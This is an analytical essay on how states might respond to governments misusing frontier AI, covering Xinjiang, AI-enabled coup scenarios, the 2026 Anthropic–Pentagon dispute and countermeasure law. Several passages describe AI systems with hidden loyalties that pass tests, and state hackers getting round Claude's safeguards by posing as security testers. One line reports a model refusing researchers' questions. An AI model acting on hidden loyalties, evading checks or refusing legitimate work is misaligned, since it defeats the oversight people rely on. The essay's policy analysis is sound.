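# International responses to governments that misuse frontier AI, and why powerful offenders may escape them

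## Government misuse of frontier AI and the kinds of foreign response

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Today these are large models that write software, sift through intelligence and work on long tasks with little supervision. Governments as well as companies buy them. Government misuse means state authorities using AI to persecute people, seize or keep power unlawfully, or attack others in breach of international law.

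A government can fine or prosecute a company that misuses AI, but no higher authority has the same power over a government. Its own courts, legislature, officials and soldiers may stop it, and if they do not, only other states can penalise it. Several regional organisations have written penalties for coups into their treaties, but no organisation has done so for misuse of AI. Even the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding treaty on the subject, sets no penalty for a breach.

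### Four kinds of misuse

Mass surveillance becomes misuse when a state uses it to persecute people. The best-documented case is Xinjiang, the region of north-west China where most of the country's Uyghurs live. Police there run a data system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which pools records from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits and flags people for investigation. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the police app in 2019 and found that it treated heavy electricity use, or avoiding the front door, as grounds for suspicion. According to a leaked bulletin from June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week; the authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" and put 706 in criminal detention. In 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that the detention of Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim groups may amount to crimes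 against humanity.

The Chinese government describes the centres as vocational schools and the programme as a lawful answer to terrorism, and it dismissed the UN assessment as disinformation. Independent investigators have never had free access to the region, so outsiders cannot say how many people lost their liberty because software flagged them and how many because of an officer's quota or a neighbour's report. The platform also predates today's large models and is not frontier AI. Much of the app's logic amounted to simple rules, and officers did the follow-up by hand. A model that can read every message and write up every file would take over that labour, so Xinjiang should be treated as a warning about frontier systems rather than an example of them.

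There is no confirmed case yet of an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group seizes power illegitimately by relying on AI where earlier plotters needed human supporters. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes several scenarios. In one, a head of state cites national security to move all frontier development into a new agency, and keeps the best systems for himself. He uses them to win landslides, take selected opponents to court and stage a cyberattack that everyone blames on a foreign power. He then uses the attack to justify emergency powers, and eventually dissolves the legislature. Several of the early steps could look lawful to foreign governments, and by the time the legislature is dissolved it may be too late for them to object.

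States also use AI to break into other states' networks. In November 2025 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, reported that a group it judged to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude's coding tool to target about thirty organisations, including government agencies. The operators posed as a security firm testing its clients' defences. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and a small number of the intrusions succeeded. Outsiders have little published evidence with which to check Anthropic's attribution, and Beijing routinely denies sponsoring hackers. The legal case is also difficult, because most capable states spy on foreign networks and lawyers disagree about when this breaches international law.

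The gravest misuse is unlawful force. The UN Charter forbids force against another state's territory or independence, with narrow exceptions such as self-defence. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began an air campaign against Iran in which AI software helped American commanders pick targets. Within a week, a UN fact-finding mission on Iran said that both the attacks and Iran's retaliation across the region were contrary to the Charter, as Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters. If the mission is right, people committed that breach when they decided to go to war. It is a separate and harder question whether reliance on software then led to further violations in how the war was fought.

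### Why domestic checks may fail

Domestic checks on rulers have always depended on people who can refuse orders. In South Korea, for example, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly. Kwak Jong-keun, who led the army's Special Warfare Command, later testified that Yoon had told him by telephone to break down the doors and drag the legislators out, and that he did not do it. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defence Command testified that his superior had given him a similar order, and that he had told reinforcements not to cross the bridge that leads to the Assembly. The legislators voted to end martial law, and Yoon gave way before dawn. He denied giving such an order, but the Constitutional Court found that he had and removed him from office in April 2025. Crowds at the gates and staff behind barricades also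 slowed the troops, but it is hard to see how the vote would have gone ahead if every unit had obeyed.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI would remove the check that comes from leaders needing other people's cooperation. Even a dictator needs soldiers to enforce his orders, officials to administer them and a workforce to fund both, and any of these people can refuse, stall or talk to the press. Once machines can do their jobs as well, the leader no longer needs their cooperation. AI systems would not obey one man over the law by default, and the three researchers expect considerable pressure against making them do so. They still think systems loyal to a leader could be deployed, because a head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces and can plausibly insist that military systems obey him. It is also difficult to specify what a system should do when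 two authorities disagree about what is legal, and fewer people check during a war or an emergency. A plotter would not have to automate the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out.

An AI system may also secretly serve someone other than the people who appear to control it. It would pass its tests and work normally until the person it served told it to act. Forethought's researchers worry more about the heads of AI companies doing this than about government ministers. As AI takes over the work of building AI, one compromised generation could build the same loyalty into the next, until a military buys one of the later systems. Experimenters have already trained models that conceal their aims. In 2025 such deception was still basic and easy to discover, and an insider would have struggled to slip it into a prominent model unnoticed. That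 could become easier if automation replaces the colleagues who would notice.

Exclusive access to the strongest AI is another danger. Rivals could hold each other in check if they all had the same systems, but training costs are rising and few developers can keep up. Governments may also merge projects for security, and a project whose AI speeds up its own research could pull far ahead. Inside such a project, a chief executive or a president might demand the strongest version, without safeguards or monitoring, while employees and the public use a weaker one. At the time of writing, no law required developers to disclose what their internal models could do. A handful of people could therefore have far better advice on hacking, propaganda and legal loopholes than any potential opponent, and could use it to get the loyal systems deployed in the first place.

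The argument assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and cyberattack, which its proponents consider far beyond the systems of April 2025. Models have improved quickly since then, but no state is known to have replaced a fighting force with them. Much less capable AI would greatly help a government that already has broad legal powers and lacks only the staff to use them against every opponent. Cheap machine labour would do the work of the missing staff and replace the civil servants who would have objected.

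As a remedy, the same researchers want developers to train AI systems to follow the law, and militaries to spread control over these systems among several officials and buy from more than one supplier. They also want autonomous weapons to sometimes refuse an order, even when a commander insists that it is legal. In 2026 the United States government and Anthropic went to court over a dispute directly relevant to this last proposal.

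### The American disputes of 2026

In January 2026 American forces seized Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, in Caracas. Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) cites two sources who said the military used Claude during the operation itself, not only in preparing it. Axios could not confirm what the model did. The US government presented the raid as the arrest of an indicted man, but many governments and international lawyers called it a breach of the UN Charter. Cuba and Venezuela said that dozens of their soldiers and security personnel died. Even if the critics are right about the law, nobody has shown publicly that Claude affected the outcome.

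The raid soured relations between Anthropic and the Pentagon. A senior official said that Anthropic had asked whether its software was used in the raid, and that the Pentagon took the question as a sign that the company might disapprove. According to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), an Anthropic executive put the question to an executive at Palantir, the data-analysis firm that offers Claude within its own security products. Anthropic denied having discussed specific operations with the Pentagon or Palantir, beyond routine technical matters with partners.

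Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, were already in a contract dispute. Anthropic would let the department use Claude for anything except mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The department wanted "all lawful uses" and would not let a private vendor rule on military operations. Mondaq's *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that in late February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened either to invoke the Defense Production Act, treating the company as essential to national security, or to label it a supply-chain risk. It adds that on 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth ordered the label but allowed up to six months for a changeover.

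Anthropic sued twice, because the department had invoked two statutes, and the courts split. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she found the government meant to punish the company for its public criticism and had no articulable basis to fear sabotage. A month later a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority did not dispute that Anthropic had acted without bad motive, but read the second statute as not requiring one. The majority considered it enough that the department reasonably feared loss of life if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply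 Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the evidence included the model's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, a problem Anthropic later resolved. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

None of this proves misuse. The judges ruled on procurement powers, free speech and due process, not on whether any agency had spied on Americans or let a weapon choose its own targets. In February a source familiar with the talks told Axios that Anthropic was confident the military had followed the company's usage policy in every case. The dispute does suggest that a supplier's refusal is a weak substitute for a soldier's. National Law Review's *Anthropic v. DoW* points out that Judge Lin left intact the government's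 right to choose its vendor. Other companies, including OpenAI, took over Anthropic's role. The appeals court also accepted that the capacity to refuse, which Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want in military AI, is a security risk. The government has a serious argument too, since an elected government, unlike a company, answers to voters for how it fights. Anyone who fears that company executives will plant secret loyalties in AI would hardly want those executives to have the final say over an army.

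The war with Iran began the day after Hegseth's order, when Claude was still part of the military's targeting software, Palantir's Maven Smart System. Maven combines satellite images, signals and other data, proposes targets and matches weapons to them. Accounts of Claude's role differ. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that commanders could use Maven with Claude to generate lists of targets and rank them by importance. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes a more limited role for Claude, as an interface that helps other modules work together and does not itself recommend targets.

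On the first day, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, gives the fullest account of the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry and relies on unnamed officials. The site had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the main targeting database still listed it as one, though walls had separated the school from the base by 2017. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but logged them in a system that did not feed into the database. The White House wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Staff used Maven to do in minutes much of the target-list preparation that had once taken hours, and some expected it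 to flag outdated intelligence. Hegseth had cut the command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and no member of such a team reviewed the site.

The government disputes critics' conclusions from this. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, says AI sifts data so that leaders can decide faster, and that humans make the final decisions. In March officials blamed human error and thought new technology was an unlikely cause. Palantir sees no evidence that its software was at fault. In September the UN mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that this strike and another on the same day were war crimes, and that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". A White House spokeswoman replied that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights", according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the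 Minab school strike*.

Much of the later press coverage retells the Bloomberg investigation and adds little independent confirmation. No published evidence establishes that an AI system selected the school on its own, or that Claude was involved. A slower, wholly human process might also have missed the error, which had been in the database for years. Most likely, software moved an incorrect record quickly through a process from which officials had removed some of the people who might have stopped it.

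### What other states can do, and with what

Foreign governments have three main instruments. Suspension is the temporary loss of some or all rights of membership in an organisation, such as the right to vote or attend meetings. Sanctions are penalties, such as trade bans, asset freezes and travel bans, that a sender imposes on a target. The target may be a whole state or, in targeted sanctions, a named person, agency or firm, like the Chinese surveillance companies on Washington's trade blacklist. Conditionality makes money, membership or access depend on meeting stated standards. For AI, this would mean access to chips, models and markets, which a government can cut quickly, as the US did when it suspended model access in June 2026.

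An instrument is not yet a regime. A response regime needs five working parts:

- a trigger, the event or finding that starts a response;
- proof, meaning someone with the standing and the access to establish what happened;
- a decision, by a body with a voting rule;
- a measure that follows from the decision;
- restoration, the terms on which the measure ends.

The strike on Minab could serve as the trigger for a response, though a rule aimed at AI would have to specify how large a part the software must have played. Proof is hard to obtain because the Pentagon holds the targeting records and the UN mission has no power to demand them. A binding decision would fall to the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto. No measure has been prepared, so no one has had reason to write terms for lifting one.

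Only a few countries develop frontier AI or make the chips it needs, which makes this worse. The United States is home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. China is the only other country with several developers near the frontier. France has Mistral, which is some way behind, and Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. Chip production depends on companies in more countries. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the leading AI processors, and TSMC manufactures nearly all of them in Taiwan. South Korean firms supply most of the specialised memory. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the lithography machines that the most advanced factories need. China also produces AI chips, but they are fewer and less advanced.

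A small state that used frontier AI against its own people would depend on foreign suppliers for almost every part of the technology, and they could cut it off. The United States would not be so dependent. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could in principle withhold components from it, but all three rely on it for their defence. China already faces American export controls on chips, so threatening to cut off its supply would have less effect. If Forethought's researchers are right, misuse could also be most dangerous where it is hardest to punish, because a coup in the country that leads in AI could leave its new rulers able to dominate every state that might have punished them.

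## What the law forbids and what it lets other states do

Most of the rules that a government would break by misusing AI are older than the technology. Human rights treaties forbid arbitrary detention and the UN Charter forbids unlawful attacks, whether or not a government uses AI to carry them out. Governments have since written two major legal texts about AI, a Council of Europe treaty and an EU regulation. Both make an exception for national security, where much of the worst misuse is likely to happen.

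### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The convention applies to public authorities and to companies acting for them. Each party must ensure that these bodies use AI consistently with its existing human rights obligations. It must also document systems that could significantly affect people's rights, give those people enough information to contest a decision, and let them complain to a competent authority. The convention itself bans no uses of AI, but each party must consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban.

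Article 5 comes closest to a rule against an AI-enabled coup. It obliges each party to have measures "that seek to ensure" that nobody uses AI to undermine democratic institutions, the separation of powers or the independence of judges. In its explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) suggests that governments watch for risks to checks and balances, including oversight of the executive. The duty is weak because a government can comply by seeking the result without achieving it, and because existing laws and even administrative measures are enough, according to the report. If a country's own leaders staged the coup, they would also be the officials responsible for those measures.

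The convention has broad exemptions. A party need not apply it to AI activities that protect its national security interests, and it does not cover national defence at all. It also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with rights or democracy. A president who kept a powerful model inside a secret project could claim that it was still under development and therefore exempt.

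The Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI exempts national security activities, but they must still comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) therefore goes slightly too far in describing the clause as a blanket exemption. According to the explanatory report, the convention also covers ordinary police work as long as no national security interest is at stake. But the government will usually be the first to decide whether its police work involves such an interest, and Beijing already describes its programme in Xinjiang as counter-terrorism.

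According to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), civil society groups warned in September 2023, while negotiators were still drafting the convention, that a national security exemption could aid authoritarian governments. They proposed either leaving national security out of the text or allowing it only as a reason to restrict a right, provided the state wrote the restriction into law and showed that it was necessary and proportionate. The second option would have kept security agencies subject to the convention, but the negotiators chose the exemption.

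A Conference of the Parties, made up of representatives of every party, will oversee the convention. It can discuss problems, recommend how to interpret the text and help with the "friendly settlement of disputes". Parties must report to it within two years of joining and periodically after that, and each must have an independent body at home to check compliance. Parties that disagree try to settle the dispute by negotiation or other peaceful means they choose. The convention provides no court, inspectors or fines. The Conference may restrict the participation of a state that the Council of Europe has removed for a serious violation of its founding statute, as it removed Russia in 2022, but misuse of AI does not by itself trigger this power. A party can leave on little more than three months' notice.

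None of this is in force yet. The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members, and takes effect three to four months after both conditions are met. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but because the EU is not a Council member, its ratification counts only towards the five. On 23 October, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* still listed no other ratification and the same 21 signatories as in September. The United States, the United Kingdom and Israel have signed, but China and Russia have not. Until a signatory ratifies, its only duty is not to defeat the treaty's purpose.

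### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act has the bans that the convention lacks. Hogan Lovells' *The EU AI Act Prohibited AI Practices* (2024) lists eight, including bans on social scoring, predictive policing, face databases built from scraped images, and software that infers certain personal characteristics from people's bodies or faces. Police may use live biometric scanning to identify people in public only to search for particular people, prevent an imminent threat or find a suspect in a serious crime. The European Commission's first proposal was narrower, and according to *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), the bans on predictive policing and scraped face databases were among those added later. Companies that break the bans risk heavy fines, but each member state decides to what extent its own public bodies can be fined.

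Several of these bans would fit a system like the one in Xinjiang. However, the Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*). *Recital 24* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) says this is partly because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and public international law already governs defence. An EU proposal reproduced by EU Monitor acknowledges that the convention has the same gap.

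The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion, so if the police also use a security service's system against ordinary crime, that use should fall under the Act. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* points out that national security and public security are hard to tell apart in practice, and that other laws may narrow the exclusion further. Judges may therefore have to decide system by system whether the exclusion applies.

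The Act also does not cover how a government outside the EU treats its own people. The United States has no federal equivalent, and its recent policy discourages suppliers from limiting how the government uses their products. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly impose such limits.

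### The treaties that already bind states

Security agencies are still subject to human rights law. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966 protects privacy, liberty and the right to a fair trial, and limits how far a state may restrict rights for security reasons. The 1965 convention against racial discrimination covers policing that singles out an ethnic group. Both treaties apply to the use of AI, although neither mentions it.

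A state is bound only by the treaties it has joined. China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it, although it is a party to the racial discrimination convention. The United States is a party to both, but has long argued that the Covenant does not bind it outside its territory. Both countries have entered reservations that prevent the International Court of Justice from hearing a case against them under the racial discrimination convention without their consent. Customary law, which binds states even without a treaty, forbids crimes against humanity everywhere.

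These rules cover an AI-enabled coup less well. General international law does not forbid seizing power at home, though plotters would probably violate human rights in the process. The Covenant guarantees genuine periodic elections, but it binds only the states that have joined it. Regional organisations filled part of this gap with democracy clauses. Attacks on other states are more clearly illegal, because the Charter bans the use of force and customary law prohibits coercive intervention in another state's affairs.

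### Retorsion and countermeasures

Retorsion is an unfriendly but lawful act, such as ending aid, expelling diplomats or refusing visas. A state using it needs no proof that the target broke the law, because it withholds nothing it was obliged to provide. A government may also stop its companies from selling chips or access to models, unless a treaty commits it to allow the trade. Trade agreements contain many such commitments, so an export ban may need a legal defence. Retorsion could still achieve a lot in frontier AI, because the countries that supply it have made few promises to keep doing so. Retorsion is of little use, however, to a country that supplies nothing the offender wants.

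A countermeasure goes further. It is an act that would itself be illegal if the other state had not broken the law first, such as refusing landing rights that an aviation treaty guarantees. The main statement of the rules is a set of articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a group of lawyers elected by the UN General Assembly, completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat much of their content as customary law. In outline, they work like this:

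1. Another state must have breached an obligation, and the breach must have injured the state that wants to respond.
2. The injured state calls on the offender to comply, gives notice of what it intends to do and offers to negotiate. In an emergency it may protect its rights before giving notice.
3. It withholds performance of some obligation that it owes to the offender, and to no one else.
4. It resumes performance once the offender has stopped and made reparation.

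Countermeasures must aim to bring the offender back into compliance, not to punish it. They may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights. For instance, a state could not respond to the persecution of a minority by mistreating the offender's citizens abroad.

A countermeasure must also be proportionate to the injury, taking into account how serious the breach was and which rights it affected, but it need not match the injury exactly. In 1978 France stopped Pan Am from flying passengers to Paris on a smaller aircraft after a change of planes in London, and the United States moved to bar Air France's flights to Los Angeles. Arbitrators did not find the American response clearly disproportionate, although it may have cost Air France more than the French action cost Pan Am. But in 1997 the International Court of Justice held that Czechoslovakia went too far when it diverted most of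 the Danube because Hungary had abandoned a joint dam project.

The measure must also be reversible as far as possible. Freezing a government's money meets this test, but giving it away probably does not. Suspending access to a model is about as reversible as a measure can be if the supplier keeps the accounts and data intact. Wiping the offender's own models would be much harder to defend.

A state that takes countermeasures based on mistaken facts, or against the wrong government, itself breaches international law. This risk is a serious deterrent in AI cases, where most of the evidence may be on the offender's own servers.

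### States that were not injured

Some obligations, such as the bans on genocide and racial discrimination, protect more than the interests of one other state. Article 48 of the Commission's articles allows any state to which such an obligation is owed to demand that the offender stop and make reparation for the victims. The International Court of Justice accepted this reasoning in 2022, when it let The Gambia sue Myanmar over the treatment of the Rohingya, a minority with whom The Gambia has no special legal connection.

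Lawyers disagree about whether these states may also take countermeasures. A 2000 draft would have allowed them in response to serious breaches. Several governments objected, and in 2001 the Commission replaced the proposal with Article 54, which only preserves the right to take "lawful measures". The Commission considered state practice too sparse to show that a right to countermeasures existed, and left the question to the later development of international law.

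Supporters have a good argument that third-party countermeasures are necessary. When a government abuses its own people, there is often no injured state, so if only injured states could respond, no state would be entitled to respond to the gravest violations. Supporters can also point to precedents. In 1986 the United States withdrew South African Airways' landing rights over apartheid, despite an aviation agreement. In 2022 Western governments and Japan froze Russian central bank reserves over the invasion of Ukraine, though Russia had attacked none of them. Martin Dawidowicz's *Third-Party Countermeasures in International Law* (2017) examines decades of such cases and concludes that the right to take these measures exists.

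Critics answer that most of the states that took such measures were Western, and that few of them called their actions countermeasures, which makes it hard to infer a rule. They also fear abuse, since a right that each state exercises on its own judgement most benefits states with large markets and important banks. The law remains unsettled. In practice, a powerful state can act on the permissive reading at little legal risk, while a small one would have to worry much more about retaliation.

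### Suspending a treaty

Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows another response. If a party commits a material breach, by repudiating a treaty or violating a provision essential to its purpose, the other parties may stop performing that treaty. For a multilateral treaty, they must all agree, with two exceptions. A party specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty on its own, but only between itself and the offender. Any party may suspend its own performance if the breach radically changes every party's position, as cheating on a disarmament treaty might.

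Suspending treaties under Article 60 would do little against government misuse of AI. The article does not allow states to suspend humanitarian treaty provisions that protect people, and answering persecution by withdrawing protection from more people would be perverse. Suspending the AI convention, once it is in force, would only release other governments from their own duties. Article 60 also does not let a state suspend a trade agreement because its partner broke a separate human rights treaty. The trade agreement would need its own human rights clause, which many of the EU's agreements have.

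### Persecution at home and an attack on a neighbour

Suppose a government runs every citizen's messages and movements through a frontier model, and police detain members of one minority whom the model ranks as disloyal. If the government is a party to the racial discrimination convention, it has almost certainly breached the convention, and every other party may demand that it stop. Each may also refuse visas to the government's officials and, where trade commitments allow, end sales of chips and model access. But unless some detainees are foreign citizens, no other state has itself been injured, so freezing the government's central bank reserves or breaking an aviation treaty would rest on the disputed reading of Article 54.

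Foreign suppliers have another reason to withdraw. Under the Commission's articles, a state that knowingly helps another state commit a breach is responsible for that help. This would apply to a government agency that supplied the model knowing what the police did with it, but a private company's sale does not automatically count as an act of its home state.

Suppose the same government sends AI agents into a neighbour's electricity grid, and they cut off power to several hospitals for two days. The neighbour is clearly the injured state. It can demand compensation, and it can respond without hacking, by withholding payments it owes the attacker or suspending the attacker's landing rights. It might also disable the servers running the operation, if it could do so proportionately and without lasting damage. If the blackout caused death and destruction on the scale of an armed attack, the neighbour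 could use force in self-defence.

The British government does not accept that a cyber operation can be illegal merely because it violates sovereignty, so a British lawyer would want to show coercive intervention or force. The attacker might also claim that its agents exceeded their instructions. But a state is responsible for the acts of its soldiers and officials even when they disobey orders, and the same should apply to software that an official agency deploys, though courts have yet to rule on this. An intrusion that only copied files, like those Anthropic reported in 2025, would give the victim a much weaker claim.

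A government that detains a million of its own citizens may give other states fewer undisputed rights to respond than one that causes a two-day blackout in a neighbouring country. This is because the rules on countermeasures developed largely from disputes in which one state harmed another, and they do not depend on how much people suffer. Even the neighbour may lack the means to respond. Estonia's president argued in 2019 that allies should be able to take countermeasures on behalf of the victim of a cyberattack. France rejected the idea that year, and Canada said in 2022 that there was not yet enough state practice to support it.

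### The political forums of 2026

No AI forum active in 2026 can penalize a government, but the UN Security Council can do so unless the United States, China or another permanent member vetoes the penalty.

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. According to Tanner and colleagues, it was the first international AI forum to bring all 193 member states together with companies, academics and civil society. In the consultations beforehand, governments ranked help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups chose safety. The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, the last session under its current mandate.

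An Independent International Scientific Panel of 40 experts informs these meetings. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations in the first report because they thought recommendations would politicise the panel's evidence. That may help the panel keep the trust of rival governments, but it also means the panel is unlikely to name an offender.

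China is building a separate body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. In July, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. Chinese officials present it as a way to cooperate on innovation.

States have held talks on autonomous weapons for more than a decade. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, report that the main UN group works by consensus, so a single state can block a result, and that its mandate ends in 2026. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate a new instrument, while others considered existing law sufficient. The United States has argued in the group that human judgement and control over such weapons are useful as guidance but not required by existing law. On that view, a commander who left target selection to software would not break the law for that reason alone.

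The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an open letter launched in September 2025, urges governments to agree on limits for AI, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. Its signatories have no official power, and the text focuses more on holding AI providers accountable than on punishing states. With weeks left, governments had not reached such an agreement. The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* reports that on 12 November the European Parliament voted 405 to 133 for a resolution calling for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. The resolution is not binding, and the model has a drawback, since the nuclear treaty accepts five states as nuclear powers and requires full international inspection only of the others.

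After Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a line of communication for incidents. These could help prevent an accident or a misread cyberattack from escalating. But they give neither government any power to penalise the other, and they don't include the states that might suffer if either government misused AI.

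## Defining and proving a violation

Other governments must recognise a violation before they can respond to it, and the offender will rarely admit to one. A response regime therefore needs a trigger that outsiders can check. Governments often prefer a vaguer rule because it leaves them free to overlook an ally's conduct. According to the EU-LAC Foundation's *Regional Organisations and Mechanisms for Democracy Protection in Latin America*, which also covers the Caribbean and the EU, governments kept ample political discretion when they designed their democracy clauses.

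A rule on AI could be triggered by a visible event, such as a coup. It could also prohibit a particular use of AI or a particular kind of system.

### Three possible triggers

A coup is the easiest violation to recognise. If troops surround the parliament or a president cancels an election, embassies and journalists can report it the same day, and the African Union already suspends members on this basis. Nobody has to examine a model, because the violation is the seizure of power, whatever tools the plotters used. But plotters can hide the preparation, and several early steps in the coup scenario of Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar could look lawful. International IDEA's *The Role of Regional Organizations in the Protection of Constitutionalism* compares the African Union, the EU and the Organization of American States, and argues that such bodies should look beyond classic coups to subtler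 breaches of the constitutional order.

A wider definition is also easier to abuse. If it covers emergency powers or changes to the courts, a hostile neighbour can call an ordinary constitutional dispute a coup. A ruler facing mass protests could also invoke the definition to ask other governments to help him stay in office.

A second option is to prohibit AI surveillance that selects people for detention without trial. Outsiders can often establish the detention from satellite images of camps and the accounts of former detainees. It is harder to prove that software selected the detainees. In Xinjiang, proving this took a leaked police bulletin and a copy of the police app. A government can obscure the software's role by having an officer sign every order or by recording a different reason afterwards. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarises a meeting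 in London in December 2025, where 76 experts from 16 countries discussed red lines for AI. In a session on losing control of AI, participants expected governments to cite national security and claim that superficial human oversight was enough. A government could defend its police software in the same way.

The definition could avoid this problem by not requiring proof that software decided who was detained. It could apply whenever a government detains people without trial and also runs an AI system that scores the population they come from. The government would then have to show that the two were unconnected. This rule would be too broad, because many democracies hold migrants without a criminal trial and use databases to find them. An exception for detention that an independent court reviews would remove many of these cases, but the investigators would then have to judge whether the court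 was independent.

The most dangerous violation, military AI that answers to one person, is the hardest to prove. Relevant evidence would include the system's training data, the list of people who can give it orders or override it, and tests of what it does when their orders conflict. The government holds all of this, probably in classified facilities. It could show inspectors an acceptable version and load a different one after they left. Even without a swap, a system with a secret loyalty might pass every test.

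A violation is also hard to define, because most armed forces formally answer to one commander-in-chief. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* suggests more measurable standards, such as a limit on how much autonomous force one person can command, or a rule that several people must authorise its use. A treaty could require governments to demonstrate these safeguards and treat a failure to do so as the violation. But few militaries would show foreigners how their command systems work, and outsiders could not tell whether a government that refused had the safeguards.

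A government accused of hiding software in a military system could not easily disprove the charge without exposing its defences, so the charge is a convenient pretext. In February 2003 the United States told the UN Security Council that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons. It invaded the next month, although UN inspectors had found no stockpiles and wanted more time. American investigators later found none either. An accusation about hidden software would be even harder to refute. It would be safer to attach penalties to coups and unlawful detention, and to let suspicions about a military system lead only to an inquiry.

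### Where the proof could come from

Procurement records can show that an agency bought a system, from whom and for how much. Journalists and scholars have traced much of China's surveillance programme through public tenders. Forethought wants a watchdog to file systematic requests for American records on AI purchases and use, and to track directives, emergency declarations and changes in classification. Foreigners can also file requests under the American freedom-of-information law, but the law exempts classified records. Contracts also reveal little about how an agency used the product.

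Investigators could learn much more from logs. Forethought notes that AI systems are in principle easier to audit than people, because they "think out loud" and create records automatically. It proposes that the United States require comprehensive logging of government AI use, make the logs federal records, and have software flag suspicious behaviour to a court or a congressional committee. But these safeguards are domestic, and a foreign investigator would see only what the government chose to release.

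The government might also alter the logs before handing them over. Participants in the London meeting suggested that developers make tamper-proof cryptographic commitments about their systems before deployment, and the same technique could protect logs. An agency would compute a short code from each day's log and give it to an outsider. If anyone later changed the log, the code would no longer match. The outsider would learn no secrets from the code, but also couldn't use it to tell whether the agency had logged everything.

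Companies could disclose which models they supplied and which safeguards they removed, but they often cannot say how a government used the models. Forethought reports that contracts often require zero data retention, meaning that the developer does not keep the user's requests or the model's answers after processing them. Customers have good reason to want this, since stored copies of intelligence work would attract foreign spies, but it leaves the company with no record of use to give an investigator. On a classified network, the developer may never see the requests at all. Outsiders may not even know which model an agency has. According to Forethought, a recent executive order gives parts of the American government access to frontier models up to 30 days before other trusted partners.

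Whistleblowers can explain what documents mean and say which are missing. Forethought recommends letting employees in national security agencies take their concerns to Congress. That would not protect someone who took classified files to a foreign investigator, which is a crime in most countries. Automation also leaves fewer people who know enough to report anything.

In a cyberattack, the victim holds some of the evidence. Investigators can examine the malicious code, the servers it contacted and the hours when the operators worked, and compare them with earlier attacks. If the attackers used a commercial model, the developer may also have records of their requests, as Anthropic did in 2025. Attackers who run their own model don't leave these records with a developer, and careful attackers can imitate another group's methods. Even good forensic evidence may identify the operators without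 proving that a government gave them orders.

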